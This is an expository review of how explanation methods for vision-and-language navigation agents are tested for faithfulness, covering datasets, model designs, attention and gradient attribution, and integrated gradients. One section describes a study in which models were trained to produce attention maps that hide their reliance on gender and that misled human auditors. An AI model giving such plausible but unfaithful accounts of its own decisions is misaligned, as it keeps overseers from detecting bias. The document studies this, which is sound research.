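# Faithfulness benchmarks for explanations of vision-and-language navigation models

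## The navigation task, the models and their explanations

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), a robot or simulated agent uses camera views to follow a natural-language instruction through an environment. The agent starts somewhere in a building it has no map of and receives an instruction such as "Go to the living room, then turn left, stop near the stove inside the kitchen". At each step, it chooses which way to go or whether to stop.

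In nearly all current systems, a neural network makes these choices and outputs an action without a reason. If the agent turns left in the living room, the cause may be the word "left", the word "kitchen", a strip of worktop visible through a doorway, or a regularity in the training routes. An explanation method scores how important each part of the input was to one such decision, but different methods often disagree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows a case in which six methods, applied to the same model, pick out different words as important. The paper introduced the first benchmark for deciding which method to believe. The benchmark scores faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's decision.

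### Moving on a graph and moving freely

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gave the task its standard form. Its simulator uses Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, mostly tidy and often luxurious. The photographs were taken about 2.25 m apart. The simulator links neighbouring viewpoints into a navigation graph, with an edge wherever a robot could pass between them. An average building has 117 viewpoints, each with about four neighbours, and an agent moves by jumping from one photograph to another.

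At every viewpoint the agent receives a panorama, which most models divide into 36 views. Each view enters the model as a vector of image features plus the heading and elevation of the camera. The simulator also supplies the neighbouring viewpoints within reach, and the agent picks either one of them or the stop action, which ends the episode. Anderson and colleagues made stopping a required part of the task, so an agent that walks past its goal and carries on has failed, however good its route was up to then. A decision is therefore a set of probabilities over a handful of options, and an explanation has to account for the most probable one.

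In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the graph makes navigation easier by giving the agent the layout of the building, perfect movement between viewpoints several metres apart, and exact knowledge of its position. They moved the same instructions into Habitat, a simulator with continuous space, where the agent has one forward-facing camera and four actions: forward 0.25 m, left 15 degrees, right 15 degrees, and stop. About 77% of the original paths could be transferred. The rest were blocked by holes in the 3D reconstruction or by furniture that someone had moved between photographs. A path that took four to six jumps on the graph took about 56 actions in Habitat, and the best agent of the time reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in unfamiliar buildings.

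This changes the decisions that need explaining. On the graph, nearly every decision selects a doorway or a corridor. In continuous space, a ten-metre path takes forty forward steps, plus any turns, and the model would presumably choose many of the forward steps even under quite different instructions.

### Two sets of instructions

Nearly all the work on explanations uses two datasets, both set in the Matterport3D buildings. Room-to-Room (R2R), which Anderson and colleagues released with their simulator, has 21,567 English instructions averaging 29 words. Crowd workers wrote three for each of 7,189 paths. The paths average 10 m, run over four to six edges, and are the shortest routes from start to goal. R2R keeps some buildings out of training because models do much better in buildings they were trained in. The first R2R model succeeded in 38.6% of validation episodes in familiar buildings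 and 21.8% in unseen ones. The success rates below are all for unseen buildings.

Because R2R's paths are short, direct and similar in length, an agent can learn what its routes usually look like and do fairly well while mostly ignoring the words. A truthful account of word importance for such an agent would give most words little weight. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset, RxR, designed partly to prevent this. It has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, averaging 78 words. Its paths average 14.9 m and eight edges, against 9.4 m and five edges for R2R by the same count, and 44.5% of RxR's paths are deliberately not the shortest route. Annotators spoke the instructions while moving through the building, and the dataset links each word to the camera position at that moment.

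In the portions that Chen and colleagues used for their benchmark, R2R instructions average 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and English RxR instructions average 113. Expert paths take six steps in R2R and nine in RxR. An explanation method therefore has almost four times as many words to rank on RxR. The continuous versions are called R2R-CE and RxR-CE. *Verify then Steer* (2026) reports 1,839 episodes in the unseen validation set of R2R-CE and 11,006 in that of RxR-CE.

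Two numbers summarise how well an agent navigates. Success rate is the share of episodes in which it stops within 3 m of the goal. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended as the primary measure for navigation generally, also penalises detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that reaches the goal in 12.5 m when the shortest path is 10 m scores 0.8 for that episode.

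### How a model reaches a decision

The benchmarks cover three generations of model. EnvDrop, from Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, belongs to the first. It is a recurrent network, which means that it keeps a running vector, the hidden state, and updates it at each step. Before the agent moves, one part of the network turns each word of the instruction into a vector. Every step then goes as follows:

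1. The model compares the 36 views with the hidden state from the previous step, gives each view a weight according to the match, and takes the weighted average. This weighting is attention.
2. It combines that average with the previous action and the old hidden state to produce a new state.
3. It uses the new state to weight the words in the same manner and mixes the averaged words back in, which gives a vector h.
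4. It compares h with the feature vector gₖ of each candidate k and turns the results into probabilities, using a learned matrix W:

pₖ = exp(gₖᵀWh) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼᵀWh)

The agent takes the most probable candidate and carries h forward to the next step. Tan and colleagues chose this version of the state, which already includes information from the words, so that later steps could use information about which parts of the instruction the model had attended to.

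Hong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *VLN BERT*, replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, an architecture that uses many layers of attention to relate the elements of its input to one another. They started from a transformer pretrained on pairs of images and text. Their model, called Rec-VLN-BERT in the benchmark literature, encodes the instruction once and uses a summary vector from that pass as the agent's initial state. At each step, the transformer processes the state, the encoded words and the views in the navigable directions together. The model averages the attention weights between the state and those views over the heads of the last layer and uses the results as the action probabilities.

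In this model, the attention weights on the candidate views are therefore also the values it uses to choose a direction. The attention weights on the words affect its choices only indirectly. The model uses them to summarize the instruction, multiplies this summary with a summary of the views, and uses the result, along with the direction it has just taken, to update its state for the next step.

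The third generation builds on large pre-trained vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and generate text. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng et al., 2026) describes a clear shift towards generative models, though it still classes about 54% of all published methods as models that choose among candidate locations. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) examines four generative models: NaVILA, CorrectNav, DualVLN and AwareVLN. All four work in continuous space and share a basic loop. The system takes evenly spaced frames from the camera's recording so far, converts them to tokens and places them in a prompt with the instruction. The VLM generates an output, which the system decodes into a few moves drawn from forward, left, right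 and stop.

Beyond that point, the designs differ. CorrectNav learned from its own failed routes, and the frames in its prompt have time labels. DualVLN passes a compressed summary from the VLM to a second network, which produces the motion. AwareVLN can write a line of reasoning about its progress before it acts. NaVILA has to infer its progress from the images alone.

All of these models carry information forward from earlier steps, which complicates any test of an explanation. Chen and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the kitchen instruction, point out that deleting the word "living" at the second step may change nothing, because the model already processed "living room" at the first step and kept the information in its state. A test that deleted the word only at the second step could therefore wrongly classify it as unimportant. In EnvDrop and Rec-VLN-BERT, this memory is a single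 vector that no one can read directly. VLM-based models receive their visual memory as frames, which a tester can blur or remove, though in AwareVLN information about progress can also pass through the model's written reasoning.

### Success rates in 2026

The first R2R model reached 20.4% on the test set, compared with 86.4% for human followers. According to Wang and colleagues, the best methods now exceed 85% in idealised simulations of unseen buildings. Individual results vary considerably with the setting. On the graph, *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 77% on R2R for VLN-AIEP. In continuous space, *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026) reports 70.5% for MELIOR-N, the highest figure among the single-forward-camera methods it compares. *PoseVLN* (2026) reports 64.6%, also in continuous space.

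| Model | Setting | R2R success | RxR success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | graph | 52.1% | 35.7% (English) | Chen and colleagues |
| Rec-VLN-BERT | graph | 62.8% | 45.6% (English) | Chen and colleagues |
| VLN-AIEP | graph | 77% | 74.5% | *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* |
| NaVILA | continuous | about 54% | – | Makowski and colleagues |
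| CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN | continuous | about 65% | – | Makowski and colleagues |
| PoseVLN | continuous | 64.6% | 62.0% | *PoseVLN* |
| MELIOR-N | continuous | 70.5% | 60.9% | *X-Nav Technical Report* |

All the figures in the table are for unseen validation buildings. For continuous R2R there are now few alternatives, since the official test server closed in January 2026. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports 81.0% on RxR-CE, well above the rest, from a random sample of 100 English episodes. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so the result is high even at the low end of that range, but it is not comparable with figures for the full set.

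Navigation models do much worse on physical robots than in simulation. Wang and colleagues tested representative systems in ten real scenes, and a model that maps colour images directly to actions fell from 61% in simulation to 22%. A system that plans waypoints and leaves the motion to a separate controller reached 51% in the real scenes.

None of these percentages shows why an agent took a particular route. Makowski and colleagues argue that the trajectory can look the same whether the model relies on the right landmarks, exploits correlations from its training data, or uses one input to make up for information missing from another.

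### What an explanation of one decision contains

An explanation scores the inputs to a single decision, such as the left turn at the second step. Each word of the instruction gets a number, and so does each patch, a small square of the camera view. Some methods give signed scores, positive for words that favoured the action and negative for words that counted against it. Researchers usually display the patch scores as a heatmap. The scores come from the model's attention weights, from gradients, or from changing the input and observing the output. The highest-scoring words or regions make up the rationale. People can mark rationales too, and how well the model's rationale matches theirs is a measure of plausibility, which is separate from faithfulness.

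The scores apply only to that decision. The word "kitchen" might matter little while the agent is still looking for the living room but a great deal two steps later, so a complete account of one episode requires a separate explanation for each decision.

For VLM-based models, past frames need scores too. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example instruction "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". When the agent stops, the television may be visible only in a recent past frame, while older frames still show the pool table from a part of the instruction that is already complete. The method therefore computes a score for every pairing of a word with an image patch, in every frame the model receives. Summing the scores over a frame's patches shows which words the frame is relevant to, and summing them over the words gives a heatmap.

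## Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Chen and colleagues later adopted these definitions for navigation. For example, if an agent stops and a heatmap highlights the word "television" in its instruction, most people would accept the explanation, but it is unfaithful if that word had no effect on the agent's decision.

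An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. Its justifications will tend to sound right because its training rewarded that, but nothing guarantees that they reflect the computation behind the decision. The written reasoning of newer agents may also fail to reflect how they make decisions.

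Factual correctness does not make an explanation faithful either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023), a thesis on models that answer questions about images, stresses that an explanation can give a correct argument for the right answer and still be unfaithful if the model reached that answer in a different way. For example, "the stove is in view" is a good reason to stop at the stove, but it is an unfaithful explanation if the model did not use it.

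### Why human agreement measures something else

The overlap between an explanation and the words people say they would rely on measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg reject it as a measure of faithfulness because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot supply correct answers to score against, only their own view of what the model ought to use.

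The problem is clear when an agent makes a wrong decision. If an agent is told to enter the kitchen but walks into the bathroom, no sensible annotator would mark any words in the instructions as the reason for that move. The move still had a cause, which a faithful explanation would have to identify.

Explanations can help people do a job without being faithful, so testing whether they help does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model worked.

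### Attention maps that hid a reliance on gender

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built explanations that were plausible and unfaithful on purpose. They trained models to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender a more useful clue. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

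R = −λ log(1 − Σ αᵢmᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on word i, mᵢ is 1 for words that reveal gender and 0 for all others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the total attention on gender words. The penalty is zero when that total is zero and grows without limit as the total approaches 1. It acts only on the attention weights, so the model can still use gender in other ways.

Before the manipulation, a recurrent model put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and was right 96.4% of the time. Afterwards it put 0.08% there, with the same accuracy. A model that never saw the gender words was right 93.3% of the time, so the evidence that the manipulated model still relied on them is a gap of about three points. Pruthi and colleagues found much stronger evidence on a second task, in which they labelled biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. The recurrent model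 scored 63.3% without the pronouns and 100% with them, and it still scored 100% when its attention to them was below a millionth of one per cent.

A recurrent network mixes each word's content into the vectors of neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the model could get information about a pronoun by attending to its neighbours. Even when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, the model classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. EnvDrop encodes its instructions in the same way, so low attention on "stove" would not show that the model had not used the word.

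Three graduate students then looked at 50 of the occupation predictions under each type of attention map. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original maps and 0% when they saw the manipulated ones. For how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons, they rated the original maps 3.00 out of 4 and the manipulated maps 2.67. A third set of maps, which mostly highlighted a single uninformative word, also concealed the role of gender, but the students rated it 1.00. The manipulated maps were more dangerous because they looked reasonable, while an auditor would probably have questioned the third set.

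The study shows that a convincing attention map can lead people to judge a biased model to be unbiased. It had three readers, and the researchers had trained the models to mislead, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary attention maps mislead people.

### Faithfulness as correct prediction

Nobody can observe a "reasoning process" directly, which makes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition hard to apply. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replaced it with two conditions that a tester can check. The tester first chooses a model, a family of interventions (deliberate changes, such as masking any one word) and a tolerance ξ. An explanation is faithful with respect to those choices if it meets both conditions:

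1. **Agreement.** The scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance: |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ. Δℓ is the observed change in the logit, the model's raw score for an output before it converts scores to probabilities. Δ̂ℓ is the change that the explanation implies, worked out without running the model on the altered input.
2. **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

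Suppose an explanation of a stop decision gives "stove" a score of 2.0. Masking "stove" should then lower the logit for stopping by about 2.0. If the tolerance is 0.3, a fall of 1.8 satisfies agreement but a fall of 0.1 does not.

The validity condition is needed because a model's output on an unfamiliar kind of input may reflect extrapolation rather than the role of the missing word. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs designed a language model to meet this condition. It learns by filling in masked text, so masked words are familiar to it. A navigation model trained only on complete instructions would fail the validity condition in any word-masking test, however good the explanation.

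Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only with respect to particular kinds of changes to the input. It may predict the effect of masking single words but not pairs of words, or the effect of masking words but not of blurring images.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify another ambiguity in the word "faithful". Highlighting a set of words can mean that the decision depends on them, or that they alone are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness (COMP) tests dependence by erasing the highlighted words and measuring how far the probability of the original action falls. Sufficiency (SUFF) keeps only those words and measures the fall in the same probability, so a smaller fall is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

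### Four navigation cases

Suppose an agent's instruction ends with "stop near the stove inside the kitchen". The agent stops beside the stove, and a heatmap explaining the decision highlights the stove, but the model stopped because it had made six moves and many of its training routes were six moves long. The heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. Its scores imply that hiding the stove would make stopping less likely, but the agent would stop anyway. A faithful heatmap would be almost blank, because the step count is in the model's memory and not in any word or image patch.

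There is evidence that at least one real agent does not simply count steps. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) tested HAMT, a transformer-based model, in 8,221 episodes. They shortened RxR routes and their instructions, led the agent along each shortened path, and recorded its probability of stopping at the end. The average was 0.65 when the instruction ended there and 0.72 when they added a sentence such as "This is your destination". When the instruction continued for one more step, the probability was lower by an estimated 0.36. With the shortened instructions, the stop probability stayed fairly constant across path lengths, whereas a step counter would have favoured certain lengths.

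An agent that compared its step count with the length of the instruction might produce a similar pattern. The added sentence is evidence against this explanation, because it lengthened the instruction and still made stopping more likely, but these results don't show that HAMT recognises a stove.

A map highlights a strip of patterned wallpaper as the agent turns right, and the wallpaper did cause the model to turn. This map is faithful but implausible, because an annotator would have marked the doorway. A benchmark built on human markings would therefore penalise the map even though it is accurate.

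*Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) gives some reason to expect such cases. The paper's R2R agent succeeded in 56.1% of episodes in familiar buildings and 47.5% in unseen ones. When its finely detailed image features were replaced with features that mainly recorded what kinds of things were in view, success changed to 52.6% in familiar buildings and 53.3% in unseen ones, nearly closing the gap. Neither the wording of the instructions nor the layout of the navigation graph explained the original gap. These averages suggest that the agent had learned the look of its training buildings, but a faithful explanation map would be needed to identify the wallpaper that influenced a particular turn.

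The agent is partway along a corridor with one exit, and the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to walking on, whatever the instruction. No word in the instruction affects this prediction, so the faithful explanation gives every word a score of about zero. This explanation is also plausible to anyone who can see the corridor.

Many methods cannot produce that answer. Attention weights over the words must add up to 1, so some words will receive weight even if none has any effect. Highlighting "corridor" would be plausible but unfaithful, and highlighting "the" would be neither plausible nor faithful. Erasure cannot distinguish these explanations, because removing any word leaves the decision almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues excluded such situations from their tests of turning by keeping only places with at least one neighbouring viewpoint in the tested direction and at least two in other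 directions.

The instruction "Walk towards the stove and stop at the stove" mentions the landmark twice, and either mention is enough to make the agent stop. Highlighting both mentions is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on which interventions the scores have to predict.

Suppose masking either mention alone has no effect, while masking both lowers the logit for stopping by D. If each mention gets a score of D/2, the explanation correctly predicts the effect of masking both but is wrong by D/2 when only one is masked. If each gets zero, it is right about each mention alone but wrong by D about the pair. No two scores that add together can fit all three results. Giving each mention D/3 keeps the largest error as small as possible, but the prediction is still wrong by D/3 in every case, so the explanation counts as faithful only if the tolerance is at least D/3. Jacovi and Goldberg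 point out that heatmaps treat the contributions of different parts of the input as independent, an assumption that fails here.

COMP and SUFF can disagree, as the same instruction shows when "in the kitchen" is added to the end. One explanation highlights only the first "stove", and another highlights only "kitchen". Erasing the first "stove" changes nothing, because the second remains, so its COMP is 0. Keeping only that word still makes the agent stop, so its SUFF is also 0, which is ideal. If erasing "kitchen" lowers the probability of stopping by 0.2, and keeping only "kitchen" lowers it by 0.5, then "kitchen" has the better COMP and "stove" has the better SUFF. Highlighting one "stove" is therefore faithful if it means that the word is enough, but not if it means that the decision depends on it.

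### Debugging a wrong turn

Suppose a robot is told "Turn right at the sofa, then turn left into the kitchen", but it turns left at the sofa. The explanation highlights the word "left". A developer may conclude that the robot made the second turn too early, and may train it on more instructions with two turns. If a bright window on the left actually caused the turn, the extra training may not fix the fault. Shanklin and colleagues warn that, in debugging generally, an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and misdirect the correction.

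Before changing the model, it is safer to treat the explanation as a prediction and test it. The developer can remove "left" from the instruction, bring the robot to the sofa along the same path, and see whether the robot still turns left. If it does, the turn did not depend on that word alone, although another cue may have taken its place, as with the two stoves. The developer should also change something the explanation gave little weight, such as the window. If the robot then turns right, the explanation left out a cause.

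Even a faithful word score can lead to the wrong diagnosis. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the robot model GR00T-N1.6 had learned to move down whenever its instruction contained "red", because the two had occurred together in training. In rearranged scenes, it succeeded on all the instructions that specified a position but only 5% of those that specified a colour. An explanation that highlighted "red" would correctly show that the word mattered, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the robot had looked for a red object. Changing the scene while keeping the word exposes this mistake.

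### What a test can prove

Every faithful explanation satisfies a necessary condition for faithfulness, so failing a test of one proves that an explanation is unfaithful. Passing proves little. Only a test of a sufficient condition can establish that an explanation is faithful. (These terms describe tests of explanations. The SUFF score concerns whether words are enough to produce a decision.)

Chen and colleagues discuss a consistency test that checks whether importance scores stay similar after substitutions in the input. They treat passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, a method that always highlighted the first three words of the instruction would pass easily without explaining anything about the model's behavior.

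Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested a necessary condition for faithfulness, that explanations give no importance to data the model didn't receive. He hid some medical test results from a model that predicts dementia and measured the share of importance that the explanations gave to them. The share should have been zero, but it averaged between 12% and 23%, depending on how the model handled the missing data. Even a share of zero would not have shown that the explanations weighed the remaining results correctly.

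Some researchers test an explanation by training a second model on only the words that the explanation marked as important, then checking whether it gives the same outputs as the original. This test assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the Model Assumption, which they identify in earlier work but do not endorse.

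Comparing outputs can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but it cannot prove that one is faithful. Two models that reason identically will give the same outputs, so if an explanation is itself a working model, such as a decision tree, and its decisions differ from the original's, it is unfaithful. But models that give the same outputs may reason differently, and Chen and colleagues use sorting algorithms as an example. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts each half and merges the results. Both produce the same output for every list, but a description of how one works would be wrong for the other.

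Two navigation models may agree on only some inputs. An agent that counts six steps and one that recognises stoves will behave identically wherever the stove is six steps away, but differently if the stove is moved. The two sorting algorithms agree on all inputs, so no change to the input could distinguish them. Input interventions can therefore show which words and image regions a decision depends on, but they cannot fully show how the model uses them. Madsen and colleagues also allow interventions on a model's internal variables, which can reveal more of the computation.

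A complete test of faithfulness is impractical even when an explanation only identifies which inputs matter, because a 30-word R2R instruction has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets of words to erase. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs. For example, a method might explain an agent's decisions to stop faithfully but its turns poorly.

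## How explanation methods assign importance

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues compares six explanation methods. Two use the model's attention, and four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input.

In the formulas below, the instruction has L words and p is the probability of the action the agent chose. The embedding vector eᵢ represents word i as it enters the model, and the vector xᵢ represents the same word after the language encoder has related it to the other words.

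| Method | Score of word i | Can it be negative? | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | αᵢ | no | none |
| Vector norms | ‖αᵢ v(xᵢ)‖₂ | no | very little |
| Gradient norm | ‖∂p/∂eᵢ‖₂ | no | one backward pass |
| Gradient × input | ∂p/∂eᵢ · eᵢ | yes | one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | ((1/L) Σⱼ ∂p/∂xⱼ) · xᵢ | yes | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · (average of ∂p/∂eᵢ on the path from e′ to e) | yes | 20 or 100 forward and backward passes |

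The double bars mean a vector's length, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A backward pass computes all the gradients at once, working from the output back to the input. This requires the model's weights, so if an agent is closed, researchers can only apply gradient methods to a surrogate, an open model they train to imitate the agent.

### Attention weights and vector norms

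The attention method scores each word by the attention weight that the model has already computed for it. In EnvDrop, this is the weight αᵢ for word i. Rec-VLN-BERT has several modules that relate the state to the words, and Chen and colleagues use the weights from the last one.

An attention weight is the fraction of a word's vector that enters the mix, but a large fraction of a tiny vector adds little. If "the" has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.06. If "stove" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1, it contributes 0.2. Vector norms therefore rank "stove" above "the", even though its attention weight is lower. In the formula, v is the learned transformation that the attention module applies to each word before mixing. Chen and colleagues extended vector norms, originally a method for transformers, to EnvDrop.

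Neither method accounts for which action the agent chose, so an explanation of why it turned left would use the same weights as an explanation of why it did not turn right. A word that made the left turn less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely.

Both methods also miss any influence that bypasses the attention module. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) noted in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a word can also affect the output of an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, through the recurrent state and memory cell.

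### Does attention explain anything?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their tests mainly used bidirectional LSTMs for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

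The researchers measured agreement between word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving out each word. With a simpler encoder that does not mix information between words, attention's agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. The researchers suspect that the mismatch occurs because the recurrent encoder mixes information between words.

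To test the other condition, the researchers changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave almost the same prediction, so they concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" was misleading. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words were strong evidence of the disease.

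Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the parts of the model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest. Setting the weights by hand breaks that connection, and the model might never produce the alternative weights itself. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so many different sets of weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

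They then trained complete models to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. The training minimised this loss:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here a is the new model and b is the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention weights. On all four datasets tested, training produced models with different attention weights that predicted about as well as the originals. However, the attention weights were harder to change than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

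Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new model's weights. The original weights were therefore not arbitrary, although on one medical dataset the new model's weights worked just as well. The test shows that the weights identify words that are useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words, which faithfulness requires.

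The two papers' conclusions differ less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation.

It is unclear how far these results apply beyond text classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that in question answering and sentence inference, the same kind of training failed to produce different attention weights. A navigation model chooses among several directions using both words and images, so it may also be harder to manipulate than a classifier with two possible answers.

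Attention weights show where information can flow, but they do not always show why a model's outcomes differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it complied. Attention on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Chen and colleagues tested attention directly by erasing words, and concluded that it does not faithfully explain either of their navigation models.

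### Three ways to use a gradient

The gradient norm measures how strongly p responds to small changes in a word's embedding. It has no sign, and it counts changes in every direction, including many that would not turn the word into another real word.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a signed score. In a linear model, where each input has a fixed coefficient, the product is exactly what that input contributes. In a neural network, it estimates how much p would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. For an embedding of (2, 1) and a gradient of (0.1, −0.3), the gradient norm is about 0.32, but the product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The word has a clear influence according to the gradient norm, but according to the product it slightly reduces the probability of the chosen action.

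Grad-CAM comes from image classification. For text, Chen and colleagues average the gradients over all L words to get one weight for each feature (each entry of the vectors xᵢ). A word's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Averaging can hide important effects. If a feature has a gradient of +0.4 at "left" and −0.4 at "right" in a two-word instruction, its weight is zero, so it adds nothing to either word's score. Grad-CAM also uses vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words, so a high score for "the" could reflect the "stove" that follows it.

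### Saturation and integrated gradients

All three methods share a more basic problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A function built with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, can rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stay at 1. Changing x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x should be assigned the whole increase because it is the only input. But the function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and the gradient norm, gradient times input (2 × 0) and Grad-CAM all give 0.

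A gradient computed at the full instruction can give a word a score near zero even when the model depends on that word, a problem called saturation. For example, a navigation model may be so sure of a left turn that slightly weakening the word "left" makes no difference, even though deleting the word would change the turn.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by measuring the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input. For input x, baseline x′ and model output F, the score of entry i is:

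IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position along a straight line from the baseline to the input, not an attention weight. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. The score is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the entries in its embedding.

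For any number of inputs, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If the agent turns left with probability 0.9 under the full instruction and 0.3 under the baseline, the word scores must add up to 0.6. Chen and colleagues attribute the method's strong results in their benchmark to how it handles saturation.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose an output equals the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight path from the starting values to the final ones. Another established method, which raises the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues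 consider the choice of method somewhat subjective. The choice matters in navigation whenever a decision needs two cues together, such as the word "stove" and the sight of a stove.

### Choosing a baseline and a number of steps

The baseline should represent missing information. Chen and colleagues use an instruction made entirely of padding tokens, the blank tokens that fill unused space in a model's input. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings for text and a black image for vision. They also recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole output.

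A navigation model cannot always meet that recommendation, because its action probabilities must add up to 1 even when it has no instruction. In the corridor with one exit, where the instruction makes no difference, integrated gradients correctly give the words scores that add up to zero, although individual scores could still be positive or negative.

With images, the baseline also determines which regions can receive credit, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. A black pixel therefore scores zero against a black baseline, even if it belongs to a dark doorway the agent is heading for. A blurred baseline keeps the image's broad colours and layout, so mainly detail receives credit. A plain white wall looks almost the same after blurring and would score close to zero, even if the model used it to judge where the room ended.

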